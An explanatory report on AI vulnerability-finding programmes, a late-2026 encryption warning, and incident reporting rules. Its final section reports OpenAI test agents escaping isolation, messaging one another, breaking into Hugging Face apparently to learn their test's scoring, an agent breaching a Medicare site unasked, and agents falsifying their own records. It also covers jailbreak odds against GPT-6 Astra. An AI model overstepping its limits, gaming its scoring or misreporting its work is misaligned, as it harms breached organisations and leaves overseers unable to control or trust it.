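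Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source projects it scans. The May figures come from *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
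| Of these, reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |

The backlog of reported flaws without a known fix grew over those months, even though the share with one rose from 6% to 12%. The number of reports grew by 3,491 and the number of known fixes by only 532. Anthropic probably misses some fixes, because maintainers don't always announce them.

Much of the delay comes before maintainers hear about a flaw. In November, about 28,000 suspected flaws had not gone to an outside firm or a maintainer. The firms had confirmed 6,009 others, but only 1,862 of those had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that it lacked the capacity to report many real flaws.

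Organisations that own the code they check can skip some of these steps. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. The 33 organisations that answered Anthropic's survey used the model and its successors to find about 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, Anthropic's own scanning brought the total to about 135,000, more than 33,000 of them serious, and more than 9,300 patches had come out by October. If each patch fixed one flaw, about 7% of the flaws would have been fixed, though one patch can fix several. Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher, but it is extrapolating from the few members that replied.

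### How good the reports are

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the terms but doesn't explain the difference. On either count, maintainers have fixed only a small minority of the flaws reported to them.

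The reports also vary in quality. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will probably never repair. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Claude also tends to overrate how serious flaws are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude considered 91.5% of them serious, while the maintainers considered 51.3% serious.

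Garrity also found that attackers were known to have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws he could attribute to Anthropic. Critics can take this as a sign that most of the flaws mattered little, but the number would also be low if defenders had repaired them in time, so it doesn't show whether the head start was useful.

### How long a head start has to be

Suppose a maintainer takes 90 days to release a fix, and then half of the remaining unpatched systems install it every 60 days. After *t* days, the share still exposed is 0.5^((*t* − 90)/60). After four months (120 days), the share is about 71%, because users have had the fix for only a month. After seven months (210 days), it is 25%.

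| Invented case | Exposed after four months | Exposed after seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Fix in 90 days, half install every 60 days | 71% | 25% |
| Fix in 30 days instead of 90 | 35% | 13% |
| Half install every 30 days instead of 60 | 50% | 6% |
| First case, but the report waits 60 days before it reaches the maintainer | 100% | 50% |

A faster fix helps more than faster installation if attackers catch up after four months, but less if they take seven. A delay in checking the report is harmful either way. The calculation is probably too optimistic about the last systems to be updated, since some owners take years, as in the LastPass case, and others never update.

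AISI estimates that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, compared two Chinese models with older closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as a four-month-old closed model on short tasks and a nearly seven-month-old one on the simulated networks. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long attack run cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable.

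A lag of four to seven months from 7 April would have ended between early August and early November 2026. AISI warns against using its estimate this way, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump that open-weight developers may take longer to match. In July, AISI and its US government counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the newest closed models, which supports AISI's caution.

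Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models has overtaken the debate about who should have access to Mythos. He is right that the restriction can't last, but it can still be worth having if people use the time to make repairs. In the first invented case, three extra months cut the share of exposed systems from 71% to 25%.

### OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

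OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but restricted particular uses of it. On 1 September 2026 it announced that the model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means Astra can, with suitable tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

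Ordinary customers get a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. A small group of testers got the full abilities first, and other defenders were to get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name them. Fortune also notes that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as an important source of revenue, so OpenAI profits from admitting the defenders it judges trustworthy.

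Restricting how the model can be used lets far more people benefit from it, but this approach depends on the safeguards. In a test of requests designed to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5%, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried 20 would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds filters outside the model and monitors accounts for repeated attempts, neither of which is included in the 83% estimate.

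Stricter refusals also hinder defenders, because someone testing a bank's systems with permission asks for much the same help as someone robbing the bank. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates. OpenAI had responded in August by giving vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Vetting takes longer than refusing a request, but it can take into account who is asking.

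### Who is left waiting

The obvious objection to Glasswing is that a private company decided whose systems to protect first. In its defence, no government had a list of organisations to admit ready in April, and waiting for a law would have used up the whole head start. The US government has since taken a role in vetting, which brings some public control but creates a conflict of interest, because a government whose agencies break into foreign networks has a reason to leave some of them unrepaired. The Financial Times reported in June that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*.

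Glasswing had no Indian members at first, and Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, reportedly complained to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide. The June expansion included India, but Anthropic did not name the recipients, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026). India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, got access only in the autumn. Even with access, it has kept its tests small because it doesn't want to put sensitive government data on servers it does not control.

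Small operators benefit when they install repairs to common software, but those repairs don't fix weaknesses in programs written only for them or in how they have set up their networks. According to *Daybreak*, OpenAI has since offered $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, community banks, non-profits and others. The subsidy makes finding flaws cheaper, but a town with one computer technician would still have trouble fixing a hundred of them.

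Admitting more members also gives criminals more accounts to try to take over, which is a reason not to admit everybody. If each member had a 1% chance per year of letting a criminal take over its account, the chance of at least one takeover that year would be about 39% with 50 members and 87% with 200. Anthropic could close a stolen account, which makes this less serious than a theft of the weights, but the intruder might find several usable flaws first.

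Maintainers have the opposite problem, because they get more reports than they can handle. In May, some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says it agrees on a pace with a project before sending many reports, and it includes a suggested fix where it can. Some maintainers have asked for unchecked reports, which reach them sooner but which they must check themselves. The shorter deadlines of January 2027 will put more pressure on maintainers, but users will also get an earlier warning when a maintainer does nothing.

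OpenAI's project with the security firm Trail of Bits tries to ease this by writing and testing fixes before the maintainers see them. By OpenAI's count, the work had identified 858 issues in 41 projects and produced 263 fixes, of which maintainers had accepted 143. That is 17% of the issues, slightly higher than Anthropic's 12%, though the projects and counting methods differ.

### What governments could add

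Governments have tested Mythos, warned banks about it, suspended access to its successor and helped choose users, but none of these steps repairs flaws. Paying for repairs would probably do more for open-source software than giving another hundred organisations access to Mythos. In November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known fix. If checking and repairing each one cost $5,000, a figure assumed for illustration, the total would be about $22 million, roughly a tenth of what Bank of America spent on its repairs and regulatory problems. The money would have to go to people who know the code, because a hasty fix by someone who doesn't can introduce a new flaw.

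A government could also set rules for admission while leaving individual decisions to the company. It could require published criteria, a reason for each refusal and a quick way to appeal, and it could reserve some places for operators of essential services abroad. A national cybersecurity agency could run the model for organisations too small to apply. CERT-In's worry about outside servers would matter less if the model ran in a protected government cloud. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), Anthropic began offering this to American public bodies on 1 December, almost eight months after it announced Mythos Preview.

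Governments have the most control over installing updates in their own offices, where they can set deadlines and pay for the staff to meet them. They can also refuse to buy devices whose makers don't promise security updates for a fixed number of years. That would help with future purchases, but a hospital with a ten-year-old scanner that no longer gets updates has to replace it or disconnect it from the network.

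## The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US government announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the encryption in use, but it did not name the methods. A software company can repair a faulty program with an update, but if the mathematics behind an encryption method turns out to be weak, every program that uses it has to switch to another method, which can take years. Two days before the announcement, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on newer encryption methods. The warning was not about this attack, although many people assumed it was.

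### How public-key encryption works

A bank that uses public-key encryption gives everybody a public key for encrypting messages to the bank and keeps a private key for decrypting them. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, relies on the fact that computers can easily multiply two large prime numbers but cannot easily recover them from the product.

If the primes are 3 and 11, their product is 33, and the public key is 33 together with a second number, here 3. To encrypt the number 4, the sender calculates 4^3 = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The bank's private key is 7. It calculates 31^7 and divides by 33, which leaves the original 4. An attacker who splits 33 into 3 and 11 can calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, then find the private key by looking for the number below 20 that, when multiplied by 3, leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 20. That number is 7, because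 3 × 7 = 21. A typical RSA product has 617 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to split one into its primes.

Elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative, relies on a different mathematical problem and needs shorter keys. Programs use both methods mostly to agree on a temporary secret key, which a faster method then uses to encrypt the data. Both methods are also used for digital signatures, which let a phone, for example, check that an update comes from its manufacturer. Anyone who broke either method could read data or forge updates protected by it.

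A large enough quantum computer, which calculates with quantum states instead of ordinary bits, could solve both problems quickly. No such machine exists yet, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been publishing post-quantum standards since 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. About 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Programs usually combine ML-KEM with an older method, so an attacker would have to break both.

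The two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on sets of equations whose results contain small random errors. A computer could find the secret numbers in error-free equations by eliminating one unknown after another, but here each step adds errors together until they obscure the answer. Mathematicians can restate the problem as a search for a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions. Both standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which improves efficiency but might also help an attacker.

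### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results that unreleased Claude models had found. One paper describes how a quantum computer could exploit the structure of the lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and none on unstructured lattices, which looked more secure as a result. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 independent cryptographers, published a first assessment the same day.

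The new attack is faster only for very large lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time as *n*^(O(log *n*)) for a fixed number of structured components, each of size *n*. This grows much more slowly than 2^*n*, but it can be much larger when *n* is small. Suppose an older attack takes 2^*n* steps and the new one takes *n*^(16 log₂ *n*), which equals 2^(16 (log₂ *n*)²).

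| Size *n* | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 steps | 2^1,024 steps |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 steps | 2^1,600 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 steps | 2^2,304 steps |

ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and gain security by adding components. The panel estimated that breaking even their weakest versions would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms.

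Most cryptographers who commented therefore urged calm. Ryan, of the security firm Trail of Bits, advised people who already use these standards to do nothing for now. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), he argued that rushing to change keys was more likely to expose data by mistake than to protect it. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, pointed out that organisations that stopped migrating would be left with methods like RSA, which a quantum computer could break far more easily.

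The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but can't tell whether improvements will ever make it practical. Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing theorist at the University of Texas, draws a stronger conclusion in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026). If the result is correct, he writes, the structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and NIST should have accepted the larger keys of unstructured lattices from the start. As of 1 December, no human mathematician had independently checked the proofs. A computer had verified the formal versions, but only AI models had compared these with the papers.

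### From rumour to warning

Anthropic had shared the results with several of the cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before it published them. During those two weeks, rumours of something much worse spread. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* traces them partly to a comment by Aaronson on 24 November. He had heard that one or both of the leading labs could quickly factor large numbers, though he didn't know how much to believe it. On 28 November an app developer posted a rumour that a lab had cracked RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people.

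The next day an Anthropic researcher posted a link to the new panel's website, which said that cryptographers were preparing to respond to a significant incident. This encouraged more speculation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* describes. Charles Hoskinson, who knew of the result in advance, posted a hash of the paper's title, which is a short code calculated from the text. He meant to keep the title secret for the time being and use the hash later to prove that he had known it. Somebody used AI models to guess likely titles until one produced the same code.

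The US government had issued two new statements by 12:35 pm on 2 December, according to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, although Anthropic's announcement on the evening of 30 November had seemed to settle the matter. In one, the NSA alone wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries which, alongside quantum computing, posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", as WPXI reported. In the other, also on the NSA's website, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

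A US official said the NSA's warning was about a different discovery from the one in Anthropic's papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Late that night, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly called for faster migration to the post-quantum standards. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had received a briefing and that the matter was "a big deal". He advised treating anything that relies on RSA or elliptic curves as affected, according to IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*.

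On 3 December Bitcoin fell by as much as 14%, to its lowest price in more than two years (Nolan 2026, *‘This isn’t over’*). Bitcoin owners use elliptic-curve signatures to prove that coins are theirs, so anyone who could forge these signatures could spend other people's coins. The fall shows how worried traders were, but they knew no more about the discovery than anyone else.

OpenAI and Anthropic revealed slightly more in a joint statement, which Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026) dates to 5 December. According to the text on OpenAI's website, researchers at each company were testing unreleased models when they separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies did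 not name the weak methods or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

| | Anthropic's lattice papers | The undisclosed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately |
| What they affect | Structured lattices, used in the newer standards | Some older methods, not named |
| Is a quantum computer needed? | Yes, an impossibly large one | Not disclosed |
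| Who can check them | Anyone | The companies, the US government and those they brief |

### How a significant threat can be neither immediate nor widespread

The statements are compatible. The three agencies denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread, so it could still be immediate for a few systems or become widespread several years later. OpenAI and Anthropic ruled out a little more when they wrote that their findings were not an immediate threat to the public.

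The agencies were also writing for different readers. The NSA wrote for the people who run national security systems, which handle intelligence, military command or classified data. Some of this data has to stay secret for decades, and foreign spies may already be copying it in encrypted form to decrypt later. The joint statement was for everybody, including people who might have rushed to empty their bank accounts.

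But most people read the statements in the news, where the distinctions were easily lost. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) puts the NSA's words about a significant threat after the joint statement, as though they came from it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* linked the warning to Anthropic's lattice research. The cryptographers who had urged calm unintentionally added to the confusion, because people could take their reassurance about the lattice papers to cover findings the cryptographers had not discussed.

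The investor Nic Carter reasoned better from the same public information. He noticed that the NSA was still recommending lattice methods, which would make little sense if it was worried about lattices, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). One of his two explanations was that a lab had found a faster way for ordinary computers to attack the problems behind RSA or elliptic curves. OpenAI and Anthropic have since confirmed that the findings don't concern the new standards, but they haven't confirmed this explanation.

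### Why data stolen today can be read later

A spy who taps a cable today can store the encrypted traffic cheaply and decrypt it once somebody breaks the encryption method. Encrypting the originals again with a better method doesn't protect the copies the spy already has.

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a test for how soon an organisation has to act. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years the organisation needs to migrate, and *z* the years until someone can break the old method. The data are at risk if

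*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 10 years and needs 4 years to switch to new encryption. Records it encrypts just before the switch must stay secret for 10 more years, so the old encryption must hold for 14 years from today.

The amount by which *x* + *y* exceeds *z* is the number of years' worth of records that the hospital exposes, if a spy copies everything. Records that the hospital encrypted before today are past saving if *x* alone exceeds *z*. With 10 years of secrecy, the figures are:

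| Years until the method breaks | Exposed with a 4-year migration | Exposed with a 1-year migration | Already too late to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | none | none | none |
| 12 | 2 years' records | none | none |
| 9 | 5 years' records | 2 years' records | 1 year's records |
| 5 | 9 years' records | 6 years' records | 5 years' records |

A faster migration here either reduces the loss or leaves it unchanged, but it prevents the loss completely only if the break is at least 11 years away. Nobody knows *z*, which depends on how fast engineers build quantum computers and how much computing an attack requires. According to Infosecurity Magazine, for instance, a paper of 23 November described using AI to make a theoretical quantum attack on RSA more efficient. The undisclosed findings presumably lower *z* for some methods, but only insiders know by how much.

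Signatures are different because someone who can forge one in 2040 gains little from an update that phones installed in 2027. But many devices check that software is genuine with a signature method built into their hardware. If a water company buys a pump controller in 2027, uses it for 15 years and can't change this method, the method has to stay secure until 2042.

### Who has to migrate, and by when

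The government already had a migration plan when the warning came, because President Trump had signed Executive Order 14412, "Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks", in June 2026. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, give deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for completion. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* gives the same dates but attributes them to a June memo from the White House budget office. Otto's less detailed account contradicts both, reporting that the order moved the final federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

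| Who | What they should do | By when | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | Buy only quantum-resistant equipment | From 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| US agencies with high-value or high-impact systems | Agree on keys with post-quantum methods | End of 2030 | Yes |
| The same agencies | Use post-quantum signatures | End of 2031 | Yes |
| US agencies, for their remaining systems | Finish migrating | 2035, depending on risk and on what products are available | Yes, with room for delay |
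| American companies, hospitals and local governments | Migrate as soon as possible | No date | No, unless a contract or regulator requires it |
| British organisations | Have a plan, then move priority systems, then everything | 2028, 2031 and 2035 | No |

The British dates come from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which kept them after Anthropic published its papers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. Some companies have set much earlier deadlines. Google is aiming for 2029, and Cloudflare moved its target from 2029 to 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish in the first half of 2027. These two companies know what they found, so their early deadlines suggest they take it seriously, but they are also young and have relatively little old equipment to replace.

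The NSA's new guidance is for national security systems and their suppliers. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists most of the steps, which anyone else could also follow:

- Make an inventory of every place where a system uses public-key encryption or signatures, including checks on built-in software.
- Demand post-quantum methods in new contracts, above all for hardware that nobody can update later.
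- Plan to replace equipment that cannot be upgraded, and isolate and monitor it until then.
- Leave enough memory and processing power to change methods again, which specialists call cryptographic agility.
- Keep track of the vulnerable systems that remain and report them.

Operators must also find and remove several methods that the NSA has not approved, including some that protect websites. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA does not claim that these methods are broken, and it allows larger versions of older ones, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap. This suggests that the NSA doesn't expect RSA to fail soon at every key size, but it doesn't rule out a weakness that mostly affects shorter keys or elliptic curves.

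The inventory is the hardest step for a small organisation, because manufacturers build encryption into door locks, printers and payment terminals and rarely document it. A town can list its computers in a week, but it may have to write to fifty suppliers to find out what encryption those computers use. Federal purchasing rules help a little, since a manufacturer that changes a product to sell it to the Pentagon will probably sell the same product to the town.

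### What to reveal about a broken method

Coordinated disclosure usually allows 90 days before publication. That is far too short to replace an encryption method, and some old devices will never be updated. If OpenAI and Anthropic published their attack methods after 90 days, criminals and foreign agencies could start using or improving them years before most operators had switched to new encryption.

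Secrecy may not protect the findings for long. OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses, and both acknowledge that American labs are not the only ones doing research. They have not said whether they found the same weakness. If they did, other labs will probably find it too, perhaps within a year or two, while the federal deadlines are four to nine years away. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that the findings might also be stolen. Both companies' defences reportedly fall short of what RAND recommends against state spies.

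Clues also become public. According to thezvi, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. They may have had other reasons, but an attacker deciding where to look would notice the announcement. A hospital technician could notice it too but would not know how to respond.

The missing details most hurt operators with limited budgets, who can't tell which of two threats to prepare for. The federal deadlines put key agreement a year ahead of signatures. That order makes sense if the threat is a distant quantum computer, because spies can store encrypted data now but can't forge a signature until the machine exists. But the order might be wrong if ordinary computers could break a signature method within two years, because forged software updates would then be an urgent danger.

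The case for secrecy was much weaker for the lattice papers. No one could have used the attack, and Aaronson saw no reason for Anthropic not to publish as soon as the rumours started. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called the situation created by the labs' silence "a clown show". In Anthropic's defence, the two weeks gave outside experts time to estimate the resources the attack would need, so a calm assessment was available the day the papers came out. But experts can also work quickly in public. After the researcher Daniel Simon openly claimed a more powerful quantum attack on lattices, three cryptographers proved by 15 August 2026 that his algorithm could not work, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). Outsiders cannot test the undisclosed findings in this way.

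The public therefore has to trust the companies and the NSA, which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. In 2014 NIST withdrew a standard for generating random numbers after reports that the NSA had planted a weakness in it. A codebreaking agency could exaggerate a danger to steer people towards encryption it can break, or play one down so that its targets keep using weak encryption.

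In this case the NSA's conduct gives some reassurance. It is telling people to abandon the older methods, which it would want its targets to keep if it had just learned how to break them. It also requires the lattice standards for America's own secrets, where any weakness would benefit foreign states. Cryptographers outside the government helped to design these standards and have studied them for years. Operators still cannot determine from this evidence how long RSA or elliptic curves will last.

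An independent panel could supply some of the missing information without publishing the attack. The companies and the government could show the findings to a few outside cryptographers, as Anthropic did with its lattice results, and let them say which methods are affected, whether an attack needs a quantum computer, and roughly how many years operators have. Attackers would also learn something from the answers, though Prince has already pointed to RSA and elliptic curves. Two Democratic members of Congress, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, have instead asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and federal officials. A briefing would help Congress supervise the agencies and decide how much to spend on migration, but members could not share what they learned with a hospital deciding which system to replace first.

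## When a company's own AI agents break in: Hugging Face, Medicare and the duty to report

An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser so that it can carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing broke into other organisations' systems, although nobody had told them to. One victim, the company Hugging Face, detected the break-in itself and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Another, the Australian agency that runs Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, noticed nothing for almost three months and learned of the break-in from an email.

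### Two companies investigating the same attack

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In early July OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards so that the test would show their full ability. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But they reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report.

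Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later studied the agents' records (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They counted about 1,200 agents that had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

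Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and went public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that it had closed the holes, replaced the stolen credentials and told the police, but did not know whose model the attacker had used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. On 20 July staff investigating the activity found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

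Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to the hacking test, but those on call advised that it could continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over a server, and they shut it down. The tests resumed on 7 July. Several employees had each seen part of the problem, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents, who could have stopped the tests, did not yet know how much the agents were communicating.

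OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied events from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the company's own investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they said it had removed nothing important without telling readers.

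### Eighty-eight days with an open flaw

An OpenAI agent researching spending on medicine broke into a Medicare website between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in California). It had tried and failed to get non-public data from a government institute, then turned to the Medicare site, which publishes statistics for researchers. There it opened non-public files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, and the government rated the impact as low.

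OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search billions of old agent runs. Its security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, according to government emails described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in early September, but that the government did not formally hear of the incident until a week later.

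At 2:42 am on Thursday 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff opened the message about 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon, and began testing the claim on Monday. On Tuesday 15 September they confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the website offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public on 24 September, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

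The website stayed online with the flaw for 88 days after the break-in. For the first 54 days, OpenAI had no record of the incident. It then knew for 29 days without telling anyone in Australia, and Services Australia took another five days to act. A better inbox for reports would have saved a few days at most. A strict reporting deadline for OpenAI could have saved almost a month, and better monitoring of the agents could have saved most of the 88 days.

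OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He said staff had written to technical contacts instead of ministers because they had treated the matter as technical (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email.

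### What the reporting rules require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws on frontier developers. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but it spells out how companies can comply with the binding AI Act, which sets no firmer deadline for reporting serious incidents than "without undue delay". The fourth rule comes from the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. That act covers the victims of attacks and binds them only once a detailed rule, which CISA proposed in 2024, takes effect.

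| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | EU code of practice | US rule on critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models that signed the code | Operators of critical systems, such as power companies and hospitals |
| Trigger | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises such a risk | Much the same incidents | Serious harm, a serious cybersecurity breach or disruption of critical infrastructure involving the model | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment |
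| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom |
| Clock starts | On discovering the incident | On determining that it occurred | On becoming aware of the model's involvement | On reasonably believing that it occurred |
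| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services; a police or safety agency if danger is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | CISA |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A subpoena, then contempt of court for ignoring it |

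The Illinois law, which sets deadlines of 72 and 24 hours, is similar to the first two. These laws also include duties on audits and security.

### The rules applied to Medicare

The table applies each rule as if it had been in force and covered the Medicare break-in. It treats 12 August as the day OpenAI became aware, though the company may have known a little earlier.

| Rule | Clock starts | Report due | Would the break-in really have counted? |
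|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 12 August | 27 August | No. Nobody was hurt and no catastrophe threatened |
| RAISE Act | 12 August | 15 August | Probably not, for the same reason |
| EU code | 12 August | 17 August, as a cybersecurity breach | Doubtful, because the impact was low and the model unreleased |
| US infrastructure rule | 15 September, when Services Australia confirmed the flaw | 18 September | Probably not, because the impact was low |

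OpenAI's email came 14 days after California's deadline and 26 days after New York's. Services Australia would have met the American infrastructure deadline counting from when it confirmed the flaw, but would have missed it by about a day counting from when staff first read the email. That rule couldn't have shortened the first 83 days, because the operator did not yet know about the break-in.

The last column matters more than the deadlines. California's law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, so a developer could break into a government website without having to report it in California. Hugging Face is a closer case, because some deception by a model is also reportable there. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed an interest in tampering with their own records, and that about 7% of the records contained small falsifications. But prosecutors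 would still have to show that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

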